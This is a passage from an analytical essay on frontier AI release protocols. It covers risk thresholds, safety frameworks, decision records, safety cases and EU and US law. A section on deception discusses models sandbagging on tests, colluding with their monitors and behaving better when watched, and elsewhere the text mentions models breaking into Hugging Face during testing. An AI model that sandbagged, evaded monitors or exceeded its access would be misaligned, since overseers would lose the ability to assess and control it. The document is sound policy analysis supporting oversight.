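| 80% | 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02 | Twice the limit |

The verdict depends on whether the safeguards stop more than 90 per cent of attackers, which is probably the estimate the developer knows least about. Police records give some idea of how many people attempt such attacks. Researchers can estimate how much the model helps by giving novices a harmless stand-in task, with and without the model. But the share of attackers the safeguards will stop depends on people who haven't tried yet and methods nobody has found.

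Suppose testers fail in 95 per cent of their attempts. The calculation needs the share of attackers who fail, so this result can't be read as the first row of the table. If each attacker tries ten times, with an independent 5 per cent chance of success each time, only about 60 per cent of attackers (0.95¹⁰) fail every time. The added risk is then about 0.04 attacks a year, four times the limit. The same test result can therefore support a launch or rule one out, depending on someone's guess about how many times each attacker will try.

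Smaller errors can also add up. With 80 attackers instead of 50, and safeguards that stop 92 per cent instead of 95, the answer is 0.0128 and the model fails.

An executive who wants to launch can therefore leave the published limit unchanged and argue that the safeguards stop 95 per cent of attackers. A protocol can make this harder by requiring staff to report the break-even value as well as their best guess. A reviewer can check the evidence for a claim such as "We are within the limit only if the safeguards stop at least nine attackers in ten". A single figure of 0.005 looks precise but gives her much less to check.

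### What crossing a threshold triggers

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels in each of three areas. OpenAI focuses on "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting this version.

| Area | "High" capability | What "High" requires | "Critical" capability |
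|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before release | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the engineering or synthesis of a threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
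| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Security controls | Fully automates AI research, or speeds it up about fivefold for several months |

If a model is rated High, OpenAI cannot release it until the safeguards are sufficient, except in the self-improvement category, where the only listed requirement is security. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI writes that standard itself, and in April 2025 it had not specified any safeguards that would meet it.

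The framework is also much clearer about when safeguards are needed than about how good they must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary from the time, welcomed the clearer structure but objected that the safeguards sections gave no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". In the worked example, this would mean specifying the 0.3 per cent but omitting both the 0.01 and the 90 per cent.

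Anthropic's thresholds look similar but serve a different purpose. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective 8 July) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Threshold | The company's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential | Keep protections at least as strong as the current ones, including filters, access controls and security | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
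| The model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses; help policymakers to detect and respond to the threat | A similar argument that holds against well-resourced teams |
| People rely heavily on AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage and raise the odds of a later catastrophe | Report on the systems' abilities, tendencies, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that the systems will not do this |
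| The model can replace the company's research staff at competitive cost, or AI research has caused a dramatic acceleration in AI progress | Security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments and externally reviewed reports | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, malicious insiders and the model itself |

No entry in the middle column forbids a release. The first two thresholds require safeguards when crossed, the third mainly requires a report, and the fourth requires a mixture of research, monitoring and reporting. The recommendations are much more demanding, but Anthropic does not promise to follow them unilaterally. It admits that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and would prefer outside bodies to judge whether an argument is strong. For now, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer usually make that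 judgement.

Which risks a framework covers also matters. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks by the model's users, so a model's cyber capabilities could reach OpenAI's Critical level without crossing any of Anthropic's thresholds. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may consider such attacks unlikely to be catastrophic, though the company did not explain the omission.

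At least in Google DeepMind's early 2025 framework, once a model reached a critical capability level, a company body had to approve its safety case before general release. Google DeepMind (2025) later described a fuller assessment that includes an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. The company also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in certain areas.

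These companies at least describe the capabilities that worry them. Stelling and colleagues compared twelve frameworks and found many thresholds that depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Most developers also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Under that wording, a company that crosses a threshold is obliged to do little more than hold a discussion.

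### When tests cannot rule a capability out

Capability tests are often inconclusive. If a protocol requires stronger safeguards only when tests prove that a model has crossed a threshold, the developer can release the model with weaker safeguards after an inconclusive result. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, the developer must act as if the model has crossed the threshold unless the developer can show otherwise.

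Anthropic moved towards this rule in October 2024. According to the policy's change log, it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. In May 2025 it could not make that case for Claude Opus 4, which in internal tests had advised novices on producing biological weapons more effectively than earlier models did. Anthropic released the model that month under ASL-3, its third level of protections, as a "precautionary and provisional" measure. The protections included stronger security for the model's weights, as well as classifiers, which are separate AI systems that scan requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic said that it had not determined whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold, but that it had ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

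Suppose p is the chance that the model has the capability, H is the harm that the safeguards would prevent if it does, and C is the cost of the safeguards. The safeguards are worthwhile when p × H is greater than C. If the potential harm is a thousand times the cost, any chance above 1 in 1,000 is enough. Filters that block a narrow set of biology questions cost fairly little, so it made sense for Anthropic to apply them before it knew whether its model had the capability.

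The case also shows that a rule about when to apply a standard gives limited protection if the company can change the standard shortly beforehand. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define each level of protection before it reached the one below. It dropped the commitment to define the next level's tests in March 2025, two months before it needed ASL-3. About a week before the launch, it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic made a sensible argument for narrowing the standard, which was that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards) than through theft.

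OpenAI followed the same approach for biology in 2025, and again in August 2026 for the cyber capabilities of its upcoming model Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that, given recent test results and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's framework calls for halting development at that level, so the response was more complicated than switching on a filter. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the assessment preliminary and paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. A protocol should therefore specify whether being unable to rule out a capability level triggers the full consequence of the threshold or a lesser, temporary one.

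The rule is hardest to apply when the consequence is burdensome and the capability is hard to measure. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It wrote a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, which was a reasonable way to handle the doubt. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold in a new version of the policy.

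### Comparing a model with what is already available

The fifty attackers in the worked example would cause 0.05 expected attacks a year without any new model, which is five times the developer's limit. The limit therefore makes sense only if it applies to the risk a new model adds, called marginal risk. But whether a model stays within the limit then depends heavily on the baseline.

Suppose that a rival has already released a model, with no effective safeguards, that raises each attacker's chance of success to 0.25 per cent. The new model would raise it by another 0.05 percentage points, which adds 0.025 attacks a year. Safeguards that stop 80 per cent of these added attacks reduce the figure to 0.005 a year. The safeguards now meet the threshold, which they missed by a factor of two when the baseline was a world without such models.

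A reasonable argument for the second baseline is that refusing to release the model would not stop an attacker who can use the rival's, and would deny everyone else the benefits. But the added risk can accumulate over successive releases. If five developers release models one after another, and each adds 0.009 attacks a year to whatever was available just before, all five stay within a limit of 0.01 but together add 0.045. Stelling and colleagues found several developers who measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could collectively weaken standards over time.

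OpenAI's framework limits this drift but still allows some. Its High threshold for biology compares the model with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release does not make the same capability count for less. But The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that, under the 2025 revision, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if the overall level of risk does not rise. This condition is hard to apply because it requires estimating the combined risk from all developers' models, which is even harder than the estimate in the worked example.

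Anthropic's clauses on rival developers have grown. Williams and Freund trace them to a narrow exception in 2023 for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the much broader second version, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures.

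The 2026 policy adds procedural requirements for cases where Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with competitors. The company must publish an analysis of their models and safeguards, explain how this affected its assessment, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and press for regulation. If the comparison is a major factor in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic also commits to saying when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. This is a decent model for other protocols because executives who argue that a rival's model has made theirs harmless must persuade people who did not build it.

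### Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause

Until February 2026 Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy's third version, effective on 24 February, dropped this commitment but kept the existing safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that it also reversed the starting point for future safeguards. Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it might lower if competitors did not match it. It now starts from a lower standard and goes further if competitors do too or if it has a clear lead.

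Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective-action problem. Catastrophic risk depends on all frontier developers, so if one pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also thought that the old policy encouraged concealment, because a company that must pause or pay for very expensive security when it reaches a threshold has a strong reason to conclude that it hasn't reached it. Some of the highest security standards may also be unachievable at present. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had said that it might do so if others made no similar commitments, although people could easily have thought the policy was more binding.

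Critics answer that the pledge was useful even if Anthropic might have broken it. Williams and Freund argue that it meant launching an unsafe model would do more damage to Anthropic's reputation. In their view, a pause would have been a credible warning because it required a sacrifice, and it might have pushed governments to solve the collective-action problem. A report in which a company admits to a high risk and then defends the launch will not, they argue, have the same effect. They also expect other companies to use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and note that some people now trust Anthropic's commitments less.

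Both sides accept that pausing alone has drawbacks. They disagree about how much one company's pause would achieve, which nobody has tested. Anthropic's argument is strongest when a careless rival is close behind and would take its customers and researchers. It is weaker when the company leads or when a pause would prompt regulators to act. According to the policy, the situation Anthropic fears "has not yet arisen". Because Anthropic gave up the pledge in advance, it avoided a decision under pressure, but nobody will see whether it would have kept the pledge.

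Anthropic has kept part of its old obligation. If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. It has no duty to delay in the case that worries it most, where a close rival has weak safeguards, but it says it would still strongly consider a pause.

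The threshold for those duties has changed. The February version defined it as compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In July Anthropic clarified that constant or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. It explained that it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and had found this difficult to define. The explanation is plausible, and the change log lets outsiders see each revision. But they still can't easily tell whether a company has improved a threshold or changed it so that its models won't reach it, especially when those models are getting close.

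After some initial dismay, Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more favourably. They think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company would not keep, and they value its new reports on overall risk. But they also name easier commitments the company could have made without waiting for anyone else, such as spending a minimum amount on its safety goals or requiring board approval for models above a certain capability. I would add only simple commitments like these to a protocol, since a company that cannot promise to stop can still specify whose approval it needs to continue.

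### Deception and acting beyond instructions

A capability threshold is based on what a model could do, alone or with a user's help, and not on what it tends to do. Two models with the same hacking ability pose very different risks if one stays within its permissions and the other looks for ways around them. The governments that signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement in 2024 listed "propensities" alongside capabilities among the possible criteria for assessing risk.

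Deception also undermines capability thresholds directly. A model that deliberately performs badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, can appear to be below a threshold it has crossed. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers this under "research categories", a group for concerns the company considered too immature for full thresholds. Under the framework, if a model sandbags, staff should find a way to draw out its real ability or use a cautious upper estimate. If a model tends to undermine its safeguards, for example by colluding with the systems that monitor it, the case for those safeguards must still hold up.

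That second requirement applies only if the model also has a High or Critical capability in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement. A model that lies to its testers but falls below those levels would not trigger it. This is defensible for a framework about mass casualties, since a deceptive model with modest abilities can't do much damage on that scale, but it is a poor rule for release in general, because such a model could still delete a customer's files or leak confidential data.

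Anthropic's sabotage threshold comes closer to a standard for behaviour. It depends partly on how much people rely on a system and what the system can access, and the recommended argument may include evidence that the model does not tend to deceive. For Anthropic itself, however, crossing the threshold leads mainly to disclosure. Stelling and colleagues found that measures against loss of control were badly underdeveloped across the industry, and that developers usually described research directions instead of safeguards.

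By November 2026 OpenAI was treating behaviour as a separate condition. In its account of how it manages frontier risk, OpenAI says it requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Monitors can catch cheating more easily when a model writes down its intention to cheat, and OpenAI also tests how reliably they can detect mistakes or unsafe actions from a model's reasoning and behaviour.

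A release protocol does need a separate standard of this kind, which should apply whatever the model's capability rating. It could define which conduct counts as a failure, such as deceiving testers, disabling a monitor or using access that the user did not grant, and set the consequences, from narrower permissions to no release. A pass mark is harder to set. Suppose Alder runs 1,000 realistic tasks and sees no failures. If the tasks are independent and typical of real use, this gives about 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a model that handles 100,000 tasks a day could still fail 300 times a day. The true failure rate could be higher if the model recognised the tests and behaved better in them, so Alder would also need monitoring that can catch failures after release and someone with the authority to cut the model's access in response.

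## Company-wide rules and records for each model, in practice and in law

Alder's limit of 1 successful attack in 100 could appear in a policy for every model the company builds, or in a launch plan for Alder-3 alone. The number might be the same in both, but the people writing the launch plan would probably have already seen Alder-3's early test results.

### Why developers use both

An executive who sets a company-wide limit in January doesn't know how October's model will score or how many customers will be waiting for it, so she can't easily set the limit to suit that launch. Company-wide rules also make it possible to compare models. If 0.5% of attacks succeeded against Alder-2 and 0.9% succeed against Alder-3, both models pass, but Alder-3 has nearly reached the limit.

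General rules can fit a particular model badly. A limit on attacks through a chat window is little use for a model that operates laboratory equipment, where the main danger may be a mistake. A plan written for that model could specify the right tests, but staff usually write such plans late and under pressure, and they can pick tests they already expect the model to pass.

Company-wide rules lose much of their advantage if the company can change them just before a launch, as Anthropic did when it narrowed a security standard about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4. The record for each model should therefore state which version of the framework applied and when the company last changed it.

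Most frontier developers have both a company-wide safety framework that defines the thresholds and a document for each model that applies them. OpenAI, for example, had defined Critical cyber capability more than a year before it said in August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, reports that further tests persuaded the company that Astra did meet the threshold. Because OpenAI applied the same framework both times, readers could tell that new evidence had changed the finding.

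### What the record of one decision should contain

Developers usually publish a system card when they launch a model. A risk report, as Anthropic uses the term, covers the company's overall position. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company plans to publish one every three to six months, setting out its threat models, evidence, safeguards and reviews of past decisions. This gives a better picture of total risk than a series of system cards, but the next report could be months away when a model launches, so each model still needs its own record.

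Neither document necessarily explains a decision. This is what a decision record for Alder-3 might add:

| Item | Alder's entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Version | An identifier for the exact weights, with the standing instructions, tools and settings used in the tests | Staff may keep training a model after the main tests |
| Rules | The framework version in force and the date of its last change | A reader can check whether the limit moved shortly before launch |
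| Evidence | All planned tests, including those that failed or that staff skipped | A list of passes alone is easy to assemble |
| Safeguards assumed | Filters on; identity checks for every customer; nobody outside the safety team can switch either off | The risk estimate holds only while these remain in place |
| Decision | Release to fifty named security firms for three months | "Approved" could cover almost any release |
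| Decision-makers | Two names, two signatures and the time of each | A later reviewer needs someone to question |
| Dissent | One reviewer's objection that the filters work poorly in Portuguese, with the reply | It tells the next reviewer where to look |
| Expiry | The record lapses if the model gains new tools or an outsider defeats the filters | Someone must then decide again |

In a model's record, the entry for safeguards can matter as much as the version. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* notes that the company designed Fable for wide public use and lifted some safeguards for Mythos. A record that identified only the weights would be the same for both, although a stranger could do much more harm with Mythos.

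Dissent is the item companies have most reason to omit. An objection that later proves correct is embarrassing and could hurt the company in court. Staff may also soften their objections if they expect them to be published. It seems better to keep the full objection in an internal record that directors and auditors can read, and to publish at least that someone objected and what the objection was about.

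### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deployment "in a given context", which here means a particular release. A safety case showing that Alder can safely give Alder-3 to fifty vetted firms would not show that it can safely release the model to the public.

In a safety case, each test result has to support a claim, whereas a system card can list thirty results without explaining which ones matter. Alder might claim that only the fifty firms can reach the model, that its monitors would catch a misbehaving employee of one of those firms within an hour, and that nobody can steal the weights. If the conclusion needs all three claims, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only about 86 per cent (0.95³). A reader who finds each claim convincing can easily miss this, so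 it helps to write down how the claims fit together.

OpenAI's proposal of 28 September 2026 applies this approach to training, well before release. Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports Altman as saying that older company frameworks focused on deploying finished models. He said OpenAI now writes safety cases before reinforcement learning runs it expects to make a model considerably more capable. OpenAI treats a full safety case as an aspiration and acknowledges that the argument may be hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

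The proposed procedure is unusually specific. As 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes it for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, it works like this:

1. The training team explains how it will prevent the model from learning bad behaviour, how it will contain the model, and how it will monitor it.
2. Another person writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must reply.
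3. Senior reviewers read the case. They include research heads or vice-presidents, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
4. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
5. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. A newly found flaw that could invalidate the case sets off a plan to pause every affected run.

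OpenAI also wants to store records of its agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter, which would let an investigator compare the case with what happened.

The dissent report is a good idea because people rarely look hard for flaws in their own argument. It would work less well if the dissenter reported to the person who wanted the run, or if the job went to whoever was free that week. All the reviewers with vetoes are insiders, so they share some of the company's interest in going ahead. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi doubts that the guidelines would be enough, but thinks fully implementing them would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice.

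The vetoes apply to training runs. On paper, OpenAI's head of safety could stop the company from training a model further but not from launching the model it already had, because under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations about a release.

### What counts as a new model

A promise to assess "every new model" depends on how the developer defines a new model, and the product's name is a poor guide. Alder might train Alder-3 on another year of security reports and keep the name. A customer might fine-tune its own version. The product team might also give the model a web browser and permission to run code without changing its weights. With those tools, a model that could only describe an attack may be able to carry one out.

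Small updates can also add up to a breach of a company's limit. Suppose Alder improves its safeguards until 0.8 attacks in 100 succeed, which is within its limit. Each monthly update then makes attacks 10 per cent more likely to succeed. The rate rises to 0.88, then 0.97, then 1.06, so the third update breaks the limit. Staff should compare each version with the last one that had a full assessment, because comparing it only with the previous version would never show a change of more than 10 per cent.

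Testing alone may not catch the drift either. In 300 attacks, a success rate of 0.8 per cent produces 2.4 successes on average and a rate of 1.06 per cent produces 3.2, a difference much too small to detect. A protocol therefore also needs triggers based on what the developer changed or how much time has passed.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies typically plan evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. Their written triggers differ a lot. The table compares three company frameworks with the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53. "Effective compute" is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. The company frameworks are from 2024 and 2025, and the companies have revised or begun to revise all three.

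| Rules | Changes to the model | Changes around the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A new frontier model for release; an update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability | A significant change, such as offering fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply | — |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | A fourfold rise in effective compute since the last full assessment | — | Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better ways of drawing out abilities |
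| Google DeepMind, version 1, May 2024 | A sixfold rise in effective compute (an aim) | — | Three months of progress in fine-tuning (an aim) |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | A material change in abilities or tendencies, for instance through further training | New tools; new uses or integrations; serious incidents | At least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| California, SB 53 | A "substantially modified" version, as the developer defines it | — | Yearly review of the framework |

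Numerical triggers are easy to check, but they miss many changes. Giving Alder-3 a browser, for example, would not trigger a rule based on a fourfold rise in compute. Anthropic's six-month rule could eventually catch the effect, but perhaps only after customers had used the browser for five months. OpenAI's wording covers tools and features much better, but staff must judge what is "significant" and whether the old reports still "reasonably" apply. They must also notice an "unexpectedly" large gain, which they can do only if they test updates they expect to be minor.

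Anthropic's 2025 policy used two levels of testing. Staff ran a quick preliminary check and did the full assessment only if the model was notably more capable than the last one fully assessed. This is a sensible compromise for a company that updates its models often, because fully assessing every update would take too long. But the quick check has to include the tools and permissions that customers will get.

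The EU code has the most complete list of triggers. It ties them to the developer's own justification, so a developer must update its report when it has reason to think the justification no longer holds. If the developer plans the change, it should update the report before customers get the change. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has adopted both the six-monthly check and the duty to revise its reports after such changes.

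#### When customers change the model

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a developer's further training of a model as part of that model's lifecycle, so renaming the model doesn't make it a new one. An outside company that modifies a model becomes the legal provider of a new one only if the change uses more than about a third of the original training compute.

The one-third rule protects small businesses from absurd duties when they adapt a model to answer customers' questions. But removing a model's refusals takes far less computing than training it did, so a customer could make a model much more dangerous without becoming its provider. The original developer has to consider this before offering fine-tuning, and OpenAI's framework rightly lists offering fine-tuning as a trigger for new reports.

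### What the laws require at each level

#### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out a detailed way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must satisfy the Act in some other way.

Each signatory writes a company-wide safety and security framework that defines risk tiers, explains how the company will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and assigns responsibility for managing risk. The company reviews the framework at least once a year.

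For each model, a signatory gives the Commission's AI Office a model report by the time the model reaches the market. In some circumstances it may send a shorter version first and the complete one up to 15 working days later. The report has to justify the claim that the risks are acceptable and give the conditions under which the justification would fail. It must also describe how the company decided to proceed, including whether outsiders contributed.

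Under the code, a signatory may proceed only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take measures such as restricting, withholding or withdrawing the model. But each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company with lax criteria could follow this rule and still release a dangerous model. The AI Office can at least read the company's reasoning and challenge it.

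This is similar to the record in Alder's table, but it leaves out the dissent. The company also shares most of it only with the AI Office, because signatories have to publish just summaries, and only where these are necessary to manage the risks.

#### California

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

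Each of these developers must publish a company-wide framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, uses outside assessors and handles risks from internal use. It must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. This comes very close to requiring a release protocol, but the law doesn't specify who decides or what level of risk is too high.

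The developer must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model no later than the day of deployment. A system card can serve as the report. The report contains the model's intended uses and restrictions, summaries of the risk assessments and their results, and the extent of outsiders' involvement. The law doesn't require the developer to explain in the report why it judged the risks acceptable or to identify who approved the release.

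#### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It also creates an office to oversee developers.

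The prohibition would have helped if a developer followed its own weak rules perfectly. Its weakness was the word "unreasonable". Developers would have had to guess what the word meant until a court settled it, which might have happened only after a disaster.

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation, which it describes as requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents.

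| Rules | For the whole company | For each model | For the decision to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A framework with risk tiers and criteria | A report to the AI Office that explains the reasons and how the company decided | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable under the company's criteria |
| California, SB 53 | A public framework that the company must follow | A public report with summaries of risk assessments | Describe how the company reviews risks when it decides |
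| New York, RAISE Act as amended | A public framework, much like California's | A public report, much like California's | No ban on unreasonable risk, which the amendments removed |

#### One document for the regulator and another for the company

California requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish, which turns their promises into legal obligations. This helps outsiders, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Running 290 attacks by outside testers can break the law if a company committed to 300, but probably not if it promised only "rigorous testing."

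A company can also write one document to comply with the law and keep its more ambitious plans in another. Zvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI divides its two frameworks in the same way and acknowledges that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law.

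There are innocent reasons for this. A regulator needs definitions that match the statute, and a company would soon stop publishing ambitious plans if it could face penalties for each one. But this means the stricter promises are in the document that the state is less able to enforce. SB 53's penalties are also small. The maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2 per cent of the minimum revenue at which the main duties apply to a developer, so publicity would probably hurt a large company more than the fine.

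### Voluntary arrangements with the White House

Two federal arrangements from 2026 follow the same division between companies and models. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, all of which apply to the company as a whole.

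The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Auditors and board committees could still be an improvement at companies that have neither, if the auditors can examine individual launches. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that even one company backing away from its voluntary promises would endanger the public.

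The federal review before release applies to individual models. An executive order from June 2026 invites developers to offer "covered frontier models" to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order calls this voluntary, but within weeks Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* called the reviews "nominally voluntary".

### Who outside the company can block a release

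#### The European Commission

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and request that a provider reduce a serious systemic risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

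These are strong powers, but they mostly work after release. The Act doesn't require a developer to wait for approval, and the model report may reach the AI Office on the day of launch. The Commission would need to act very quickly, or already know of the problem, to keep a model off the market entirely.

#### The United States in practice

No American law gives an agency a general power to approve frontier models, but in June 2026 the government limited access to some of them by other means. A Reuters report carried by TechCentral describes an export-control order of 12 June that required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its frontier models. Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. Two weeks later the government allowed it to give Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. In the same month OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted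 partners at the government's request.

OpenAI accepted this as a temporary step but opposed making it permanent. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government "picking the customers".

Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by the policy writer Dean Ball, makes the more basic objection that the voluntary scheme had become a licensing system in practice, but nobody, apparently not even the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. This is the Alder problem again, this time in government. A company can't prepare for a standard that doesn't exist, or show that an official applied it unfairly.

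#### Anthropic's proposals

In June 2026 Amodei proposed a system modelled on aviation. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The third party could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release.

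Amodei said he had not asked for this earlier because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. He thought detailed rules would have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks, and that transparency laws would reveal more in the meantime. He now thinks the evidence is clear enough, especially after Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software.

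Anthropic's accompanying proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, limits the rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Penalties would rise with global revenue and with repeated violations. Tying fines to revenue deters violations much better than California's flat maximum does.

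At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and set out five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on AI systems that improve their successors, and a pace of development that safety work can match. According to InfoCom, risk assessments would cover internal training and use as well as release, and companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve future ones. InfoCom also reports that the government could, under certain conditions, stop a company from training or deploying a model if its capabilities had passed set limits and its safeguards had not improved to match.

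Extending the controls to training addresses a weakness in the June plan. The aviation model relies on checks before passengers board, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during tests, before anyone had proposed releasing them. However, controls on training are more intrusive than checks before release, and harder to enforce because an inspector has to know that a run is taking place.

#### OpenAI's proposals

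OpenAI's position changed considerably over the year. Its June 2026 blueprint assigned testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal agency. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that no single state can fully match the federal government's expertise, resources and access.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that CAISI could not block deployment, even though its evaluation would be mandatory, and that a developer could launch if CAISI missed its deadline. The number of models evaluated before release would therefore depend on the agency's staffing. If CAISI could finish 20 evaluations a year and five developers each released six covered models in that time, ten of the thirty could launch without a completed evaluation.

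Under the opposite default, a launch would have to wait for CAISI however long it took, so an understaffed or hostile agency could stop a harmless model without giving a reason.

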